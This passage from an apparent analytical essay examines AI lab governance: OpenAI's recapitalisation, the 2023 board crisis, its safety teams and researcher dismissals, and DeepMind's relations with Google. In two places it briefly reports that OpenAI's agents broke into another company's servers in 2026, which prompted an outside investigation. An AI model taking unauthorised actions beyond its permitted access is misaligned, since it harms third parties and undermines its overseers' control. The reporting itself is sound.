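The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with about 26% of the company. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued that stake at roughly $130 billion and said the Foundation would get more shares if OpenAI's valuation reached a certain milestone. Microsoft got 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* (2025). Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, but OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services (Fortune, 2025). As both a major shareholder and a major supplier, Microsoft is what *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls a superstakeholder.

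Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI turns out to be worth. Suppose that under the cap, investors and staff together could have collected at most $1 trillion. (The real figure is not public.) If OpenAI were worth $1.25 trillion, the Foundation would have received $250 billion under the cap, while its 26% of the shares would be worth $325 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the cap, while its shares would be worth $2.6 trillion. With this assumed cap, the two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion.

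The exchange therefore favoured the Foundation if OpenAI became only one of the world's largest companies, and cost it most if OpenAI captured wealth on a scale no company ever had, which is the case the cap was meant for. With the cap in this example, investors and staff would also have gained nothing as the company grew from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. They now get 74% of that growth, so the new structure lacks the protection OpenAI once gave as its reason for the cap, which was that it removed the incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

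### Who controls OpenAI now

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of share, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation must also approve any sale of the company, any change to its mission, and the creation of any other shares that vote on directors. These rights do not depend on the Foundation's 26% stake, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), written with Orson Aguilar, warned investors that many of them would be surprised to learn this.

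These rights have two gaps. The Foundation can remove directors, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain describes that right as "non-exclusive", meaning others may be able to remove them too. The Foundation's board may also decide to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material cut in its rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, but has no veto under the memorandum and would have to go to court to stop it.

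On safety, the conditions are stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. When OpenAI's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra precautions or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.

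Bracy points out that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions". If OpenAI shortened a test to launch a product before a competitor, one director might call that a safety decision, in which shareholders' interests are irrelevant, and another might call it a product decision. The directors would have to settle this themselves, and most of them sit on both boards. The 2019 rules kept directors with a financial stake out of such decisions, whereas the 2025 agreement relies more on directors with two roles to keep those roles separate. It requires them to attend annual training on their duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

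### The first year

The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have at least one Foundation director besides Kolter who was not on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He became the second of the Foundation's 11 directors to serve only on its board. Two finance executives who had joined in July sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, concluded that OpenAI had met the agreement's minimum requirement but not its intent. That seems fair, although appointing Christiano was more than a formality, since OpenAI could have chosen somebody much less likely to object.

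The critics also listed business dealings in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Altman had stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI. These interests put financial pressure on the board that neither the profit cap nor the Class N shares could prevent, though they do not prove that anyone chose a worse supplier for private gain.

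The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with assets of about $167 billion, more than any other American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025% of its year-end assets.

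That comparison is a little unfair, because the recapitalisation came only in late October and the shares had no public market. The $41 million was also more than five times the $7.6 million that Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc* lists for 2024. By December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). But $1 billion is only 0.6% of its assets. American law would make a private foundation of this size pay out about 5% a year, or more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation.

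These assets also make it harder for the Foundation to guard the mission. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presented it as an advantage that the Foundation's stake would be worth more as the company succeeded. But if the safety committee halts an important product, the Foundation loses money it could have spent on curing diseases. A director might sincerely conclude that the grants would do humanity more good than halting the product. Selling the ordinary shares and keeping Class N would remove much of this conflict, but the Foundation has good financial reasons not to sell most of its stake before a public offering.

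Critics have emphasised the removal of safety from OpenAI's mission statement. In its *Form 990* for 2023, the tax return of an American nonprofit, OpenAI said its goal was to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". In the 2024 form, the mission is only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The omission looks bad because OpenAI was restructuring at the time, but it is weak evidence of a change in policy. The shorter wording is close to that of the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI's duties come from its certificate of incorporation and its agreements with the attorneys general, which mention safety repeatedly.

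Whether the Foundation will use its powers matters much more. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, so the episode is weak evidence against Weissman's claim.

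### What Musk's lawsuit revealed about motives

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He alleged that they had breached a charitable trust, by accepting gifts for one purpose and using them for another, and had unjustly enriched themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. It made private emails, messages and a journal public, and these are the best available evidence of what the founders wanted.

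Both sides in Musk's lawsuit agreed that OpenAI had needed enormous sums. "Even raising several hundred million won't be enough," Musk wrote to the other founders in 2018, adding that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". This email is more persuasive than anything said in court. OpenAI's lawyers had an interest in showing that a for-profit company was unavoidable, whereas Musk wrote nearly the same thing six years before suing, and it undermines his own case.

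The founders also wanted control. The Ringer quotes a journal that Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept at the time, in which he wondered when the chance would come to "be free and truly own my destiny". Musk's lawyers could present this as the ambition of a man who wanted his own company, but it could equally describe someone tired of depending on Musk, who was then fighting for control of the laboratory. The founders agreed about the money and quarrelled about who would be in charge, so the need for computers does not fully explain the dispute, and sufficient donations might not have kept them together.

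The trial did not settle whether they also wanted to get rich. Musk's lawyers argued that after Microsoft's $10 billion deal of 2023, OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety and "enriched investors and insiders". OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had come with no conditions, that he had supported a for-profit company, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had since founded.

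On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed two years for one claim and three for the other. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, so the verdict is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promises.

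Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a restraint that an organisation loosens gradually. OpenAI created its company in 2019 and raised money from Microsoft in stages over the next four years. A donor who sues at the first step may be unable to show much harm, but waiting until the harm is obvious may mean missing the deadline to sue, as Musk did.

### Could donations or public money have paid for it?

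Donations could probably have paid for a smaller laboratory, and perhaps for a leading one until about 2023. Microsoft's $13 billion works out at roughly $3 billion a year, and the largest charitable foundations give away similar sums, so this was possible in principle. Karan Girotra of Cornell Tech told O'Brien that people can build big things with nonprofit money alone, but that AI was a risky investment in OpenAI's early years because nobody knew whether it would work. Philanthropists would have had to make OpenAI one of the world's largest charitable projects several years before ChatGPT, when its donors had given about $130 million in total.

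It's hard to see how donors could have kept up after 2023. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026. The Foundation's entire $167 billion would cover only about one and a third such rounds, and that wealth exists only because investors value OpenAI so highly.

Governments could have afforded more. They have spent tens of billions on space programmes, and a rich country could easily afford $3 billion a year. But some government would have had to bet on OpenAI's methods when most people at Microsoft doubted them. Public funding would also have brought different pressures. In the race model's terms, a government may feel at least as much enmity towards a rival government as a company feels towards its competitors.

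So the founders were right that donations could not keep OpenAI at the frontier for long, and public money was only a theoretical alternative. But they had chosen to stay at the frontier, as the Charter made explicit. OpenAI could have remained a nonprofit indefinitely if it had only studied other organisations' models, although it would then have had much less influence on how companies built AI. The need for capital also does not by itself explain why OpenAI removed the profit cap, since it had raised $13 billion from Microsoft with the cap in place. The argument that it had to remove the cap is stronger for the later sums, which were about ten times as large, but no one tested whether investors would have supplied them under a cap.

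### Can the law hold a limit?

The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI's leaders wanted to end that control and had a strong financial reason to finish restructuring quickly, but they still had to change their plan. This restraint survived under pressure, which counts against the claim that restraint was bound to fail.

The attorneys general's success depended on the founders' decision in 2015 to start OpenAI as a nonprofit, which gave the two officials authority over its assets and a duty to protect them. They would have had much less authority over an ordinary company that merely promised to be careful. Unlike Musk, they also acted in time. Jennings began her review before OpenAI had published its plan, and OpenAI wanted both officials' agreement before going ahead.

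The attorneys general did not save the profit cap, and charity law gave them little reason to try. The law protects a charity's assets, so a charity can usually exchange one asset for another if the price is fair. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to do a financial analysis of the transaction, and Bonta's agreement depends on the transaction being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. By that standard, the nonprofit could give up its claim to profits above the cap in return for enough shares. But the cap had also restrained investors' incentives, and compensating the nonprofit does not restore that restraint.

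The two outcomes fit the expectation that companies first drop the restraints that most hinder their business. The cap deterred investors OpenAI wanted, whereas the Foundation's control has not noticeably hurt fundraising. Five months after the attorneys general secured that control, investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. They may accept that the nonprofit can stop a release, or they may agree with Weissman and expect it never to do so. If they do expect that, the control has survived because it hinders the company little, and it will be properly tested when the Foundation's directors want to stop something that the company badly wants to sell.

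The law can't make those directors act. California can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement, neither side can end it alone, and Bracy reports that the attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. These powers make it harder for OpenAI to quietly abolish the Foundation's control, but a judge can much more easily tell whether the Foundation still holds its Class N shares than whether its safety committee was too lenient about a new model.

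### The share sale

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 and said it had not decided on the timing. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that advisers had reportedly offered a choice between selling shares in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to justify a $1 trillion valuation.

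In September Altman ruled out going public in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and public alarm about AI was rising. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes Altman defending the "incredibly complicated structure" by saying that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business". Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, report that he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company". His concern may well have been sincere, but OpenAI already had a commercial reason to wait, so the delay is little evidence of how much money it would give up for safety.

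Its finances then got worse. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it expected. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put the company's operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for.

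*OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 4 December that Brockman had made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure in a memo. The measure counts a dollar earned soon for more than a dollar earned later, so it favours products that OpenAI can sell quickly. OpenAI now expects to offer its shares to the public in the first half of 2027. Buyers will have no vote on who joins the board unless the Foundation agrees to change the rules.

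## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023, and what followed for its safety staff

A nonprofit board has used its full power over a leading AI company only once. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, and four days later they agreed to take him back. Fortune (2023) concluded that "the money won". Money helped to defeat the board, but the directors also told almost nobody why they had acted. It is hard to know whether a better-prepared board would have lost too.

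### From dismissal to reinstatement

The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on technology policy at Georgetown University. They held no equity in OpenAI, as the company pointed out when it announced the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023), so they were mission guardians in the full sense. Sutskever and the three independent directors all voted for the dismissal, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site.

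On Thursday evening the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that Murati warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. At noon on Friday the directors told Altman he was dismissed and published their reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. Brockman lost his seat on the board and resigned within hours, and the head of research resigned that night.

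On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who came with him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity (shares OpenAI had promised them but they had not yet earned). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella later acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion.

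On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Shear soon threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, from automated-website.pages.dev, reports that the letter had more than 750 signatures, nearly the whole staff. Sutskever also signed it.

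The directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he was "not excited" about the idea.

By Tuesday Altman was negotiating over a new board and checking names with Microsoft by text message. Nadella and Kevin Scott rejected at least one candidate. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director who had voted for the dismissal and kept a seat. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes Nadella as saying that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

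### What the directors objected to

The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal and found that a breakdown in trust had caused it, rather than concern about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Testimony at the 2026 trial supports the finding about trust. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", and at the board's request he set it out in a 52-page document. McCauley described repeated crises and said the board doubted what its chief executive told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

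But a board that supervises dangerous technology cannot easily separate trust from safety. McCauley and Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman called the release a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. That is a reasonable defence of the product, but directors cannot stop a release they hear about after the public does. In his document, Sutskever also accused Altman of creating conditions bad for developing AGI safely. So even if the directors objected only to Altman's lack of candour, they were worried about losing the information they needed to enforce any restraint.

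Musk's lawyers went further and alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, their paid expert on nonprofits, testified that no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he assumed the allegation was true, and the jury never decided whether it was.

WilmerHale's conclusion would carry more weight if outsiders could check it. The journalist Ronan Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving. But the firm never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article.

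Commercial pressure was growing in the period the directors complained about. Murati noted in 2022 that the goal people inside OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue, which Altman had told staff they must reach to secure Microsoft's next investment. This doesn't show that Altman kept things from the board to make money, and most of McCauley's complaints could apply equally to the head of a charity.

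### Why nearly everyone signed

Employees were waiting to sell shares when the board acted, which gave them more than an ordinary interest in the company's success and strengthens the case that they were protecting their equity. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors began pulling out of the sale and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale went through three months later at nearly three times the previous year's price. An employee with most of their wealth in OpenAI had good reason to want the crisis over quickly.

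Microsoft's offer complicates this explanation. Its $25 billion estimate comes to roughly $33 million for each of 750 people, although senior staff would have received far more than junior ones. If employees trusted Microsoft to match their equity, they could threaten to leave without risking much, which made the threat believable. But then they would also have been about as rich at Microsoft as at OpenAI, and money alone would not explain why they wanted the old company back. (They may not have known the figure, or may have doubted that Microsoft would pay it.)

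Some people clearly acted for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, told the jury that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care less about safety. Murati thought Altman deceptive but wanted him to stay because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever voted for the dismissal despite owning a stake worth about $7 billion by May 2026. He then voted to reinstate Altman, which he described as "a Hail Mary", because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

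The number of signatures is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty or greed than it seems. Employees who expected most of their colleagues to leave had a reason to sign whatever they thought of Altman, because staying would have meant working at an almost empty company. Each new signature strengthened that reason for everyone else.

The board also gave the staff little reason to take its side. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and Nadella could not get a clear answer from them either. He called their conduct "amateur city", Courthouse News reports in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. McCauley testified that the directors had meanwhile heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The most likely reason the staff did not side with the board is that equity made most of them afraid the company would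 collapse, and the board's silence gave them no reason to risk it.

### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Several of the board's mistakes were avoidable. The directors had a 52-page document but did not use it to make their case to the staff. They gave their chosen successor less than a day to prepare, and she was soon working to bring Altman back. They may have kept the plan secret because they thought Altman would turn people against them if he knew, but that does not explain why they stayed silent after the announcement. Even given the directors' duty to protect the mission, a dismissal without explanation was always likely to look like overreach.

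Even a much more skilful board would have struggled to counter Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the staff's threat to leave together far more credible. Without it, employees would have had to scatter among competitors or start a new company, and some would probably have stayed. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same work there, without a nonprofit in control. If the directors had held firm, they would have kept their legal authority over OpenAI but lost their influence over what its researchers built.

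A merger with Anthropic might have kept the technology in the hands of people who shared the directors' concerns, but Microsoft could veto one under terms agreed in 2019. Microsoft had no veto over the choice of chief executive, but it got the one it wanted by offering jobs.

These facts fit the tendency claim better than the inevitability claim. Any OpenAI board would have faced a staff and a supplier with billions of dollars at stake and the power to cripple the company. But defeat was inevitable only if a board with a public case, a committed successor and some staff support would also have lost, and no such board has tried. The nonprofit also kept its legal control, which the two attorneys general were able to preserve two years later. The directors who exercised that control changed immediately, and Campbell worried that the new ones lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

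### A fifth of the computing power

The board's defeat also weakened the staff working on the most distant dangers. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a large commitment for a company short of chips. In early 2023, before ChatGPT had a paid version, OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

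The promise was also vague. One of the people who spoke to Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team might have expected any of these amounts:

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
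| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The team got 1% or 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to the New Yorker. On the first two interpretations, OpenAI was breaking its promise from the start. On the third, no one could have said so until 2027, but the team did not last long enough to receive the rest. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 ten months after announcing it.

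Kahn's sources said that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for more. One disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if the company had never given the team many chips and gave it even fewer after Sutskever lost his fight with the chief executive.

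When he resigned, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI should concentrate on testing the models it was developing and rely less on theory about future ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they added that meeting their safety standard might delay releases and that this was "ok". Their view of the research is defensible, since theories about systems that don't exist can easily be wrong. It was also commercially convenient, because testing the next product makes it easier to sell, whereas research on controlling a superhuman system earns nothing until somebody builds one.

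### Who left, and which teams closed

Money affected safety staff most directly through their exit agreements. Until May 2024, departing employees had to promise not to criticise OpenAI, and those who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But even an unenforced threat works if people believe it. The agreements are better evidence that equity weakened restraint than anything in the staff letter, because they made employees' equity depend on their silence.

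The following month, current and former employees published a letter calling for protection for people who warn about AI risks. About half signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said his concerns about OpenAI's culture had begun before the board acted, so the events of November 2023 can't have caused all of them.

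The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, was more closely connected with the board. By his account, relayed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI officially warned him for sending the directors a memo about weak security. Before dismissing him in 2024, it questioned him about the team's loyalty and his actions during the board crisis. Officially, it dismissed him mainly for sharing a document with outside researchers.

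OpenAI went on closing or reorganising its safety teams. The technology news site TNW described the first three cases below. It reported the fourth in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), to which OpenAI objected:

| Team | Its task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more intelligent than people | Closed in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing for the risks of AGI | Closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
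| Mission Alignment | Succeeding Superalignment | Closed in February 2026, after 16 months |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | Split among other teams by August 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

A company can close a team and continue its work. In the case of Preparedness, OpenAI said it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to its head of safety. Specialists working alongside product developers may have more influence than a separate group that nobody listens to, but they depend on managers who have products to release. After four reorganisations in just over two years, it is also hard for outsiders to tell who is responsible for what. Campbell, who left when AGI Readiness closed, testified that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission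 without that kind of work.

Researchers can protect a company's mission by threatening to leave only if the company badly needs them. In November 2023 over 750 OpenAI employees threatened to leave at once, with a single employer ready to hire them, and the board gave in within days. The safety researchers left a few at a time, and OpenAI's commercial success depended much less on Superalignment's 25 members than on the staff as a whole.

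Individual disputes are harder to interpret. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO, an American radio station, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". No public evidence settles which account is right.

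### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in early October 2026. They had been in dispute with the company over how freely staff could talk to outsiders. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

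ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its "near-term interests". OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

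OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge whether their dismissal was fair. A company that holds dangerous technology needs rules about sensitive information, and safety researchers can break them. OpenAI had also invited METR in, and METR published a detailed report in August, so OpenAI was not trying to keep the whole incident secret. But the people who explain a company's failures to an outside evaluator are also the most likely to reveal something it would prefer to keep private. The three researchers feared that their dismissal would discourage open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

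## DeepMind inside Google, 2014–2026

After 2014 DeepMind had a single owner that could fund it entirely. Most of its restraints still failed, and a need to raise money cannot explain this, because DeepMind never had to win over new investors as OpenAI did. Google refused DeepMind a separate legal structure in 2021 and merged it with another laboratory in 2023 to catch up with competitors. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use its AI for classified work, although DeepMind's founders had sold the company on condition that its technology would not be used for military purposes.

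### The terms of the sale

Google paid a reported $600 million for DeepMind, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. DeepMind had no income, and it needed scarce researchers and a lot of computing power. Google made large profits from search advertising and could afford to wait years for a return, so Hassabis did not have to court investors.

Besides the ethics board, the founders asked for a ban on military work. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, cites Hassabis's statement that the agreement ruled out using DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban had exceptions or what would happen if Google broke it. The sellers had the best claim to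 enforce the ban, but they now worked for Google.

Outsiders know even less about the ethics board, whose members DeepMind declined to name. It met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. There is no public record of a second meeting. Hassabis had hoped that a single team would build AGI, but later that year Musk helped to found a rival team.

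DeepMind later set up an Institutional Review Committee. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, credit it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Such a committee can therefore influence what a laboratory publishes, but they point out that an ethics board usually cannot force a company's directors to do anything, so it works only if the directors are willing to listen. Google set up its own outside council in 2019 and closed it a week later after protests about some of its members.

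### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's leaders also tried to change who controlled the laboratory. They began discussing this around 2015, when Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet. The journalist Parmy Olson revealed the talks in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. The options included a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-style legal structure, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reports that the leaders feared letting a single company control AI as powerful as they expected to build. Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes plans for a "global interest company", which would have served the public under independent directors while Google continued to fund it.

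Much of this account comes from people Olson does not name. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* repeats the Journal's report that Google called off the talks, which the Journal attributed to "people familiar with the matter". Some of those people may have wanted independence themselves. But Hassabis has since discussed the failed attempt with Mallaby, so there is little doubt it happened.

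Google's reasons are less certain. The Journal's sources said a separate structure made little financial sense for Alphabet, given how much it had already invested. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had also called AI the key to the company's future. Google had covered DeepMind's losses for seven years, and most owners in that position would have refused to let other people decide what they could do with the results. The talks ended about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, so Google's alarm over ChatGPT cannot explain the refusal. DeepMind got an ethics board, staffed mostly by Google executives, instead of independent directors.

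Mallaby's account draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis told Mallaby that he had first wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a say in decisions. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) reports Hassabis's objection that an oversight board would probably make the wrong decision in a real crisis. Hassabis may really have concluded this, but people who have lost a negotiation have good reason to say that what they wanted was not worth having.

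Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board in a crisis, but owns shares in the company, has friends among its managers and works with less transparency. Turner seems right about incentives, but Hassabis has the better case on information, because an executive usually hears about a product before its release, whereas two of OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

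### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes this as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had also said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

As head of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, Hassabis gained influence over Google's main AI products, but his researchers became less free to ignore those products. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) describes how he moved them onto shared code and set them defined goals, using "strike teams" like those he knew from developing video games. Within two and a half years, Gemini, Google's family of AI models, was beating OpenAI's models on benchmarks.

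Competition explains the merger much better than it explains the end of the independence talks. Google could see that a better chatbot might take users from its search engine, so no investor had to demand the merger. The merger broke no known promise, but it left DeepMind much less separate from Google's business.

It also made Hassabis's personal position more important, and in August 2026 he stopped running the laboratory day to day. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory and reported to Pichai. Hassabis said he wanted time to influence what was coming, and he may still have a good deal of influence. But unlike a right to appoint directors, trust between two people does not pass automatically to a successor.

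### How Google adopted and dropped its weapons pledge

Google's strongest written limits on military AI came from staff pressure in 2018. The company was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recounts that Google then published AI principles with a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The rules for military use changed as follows:

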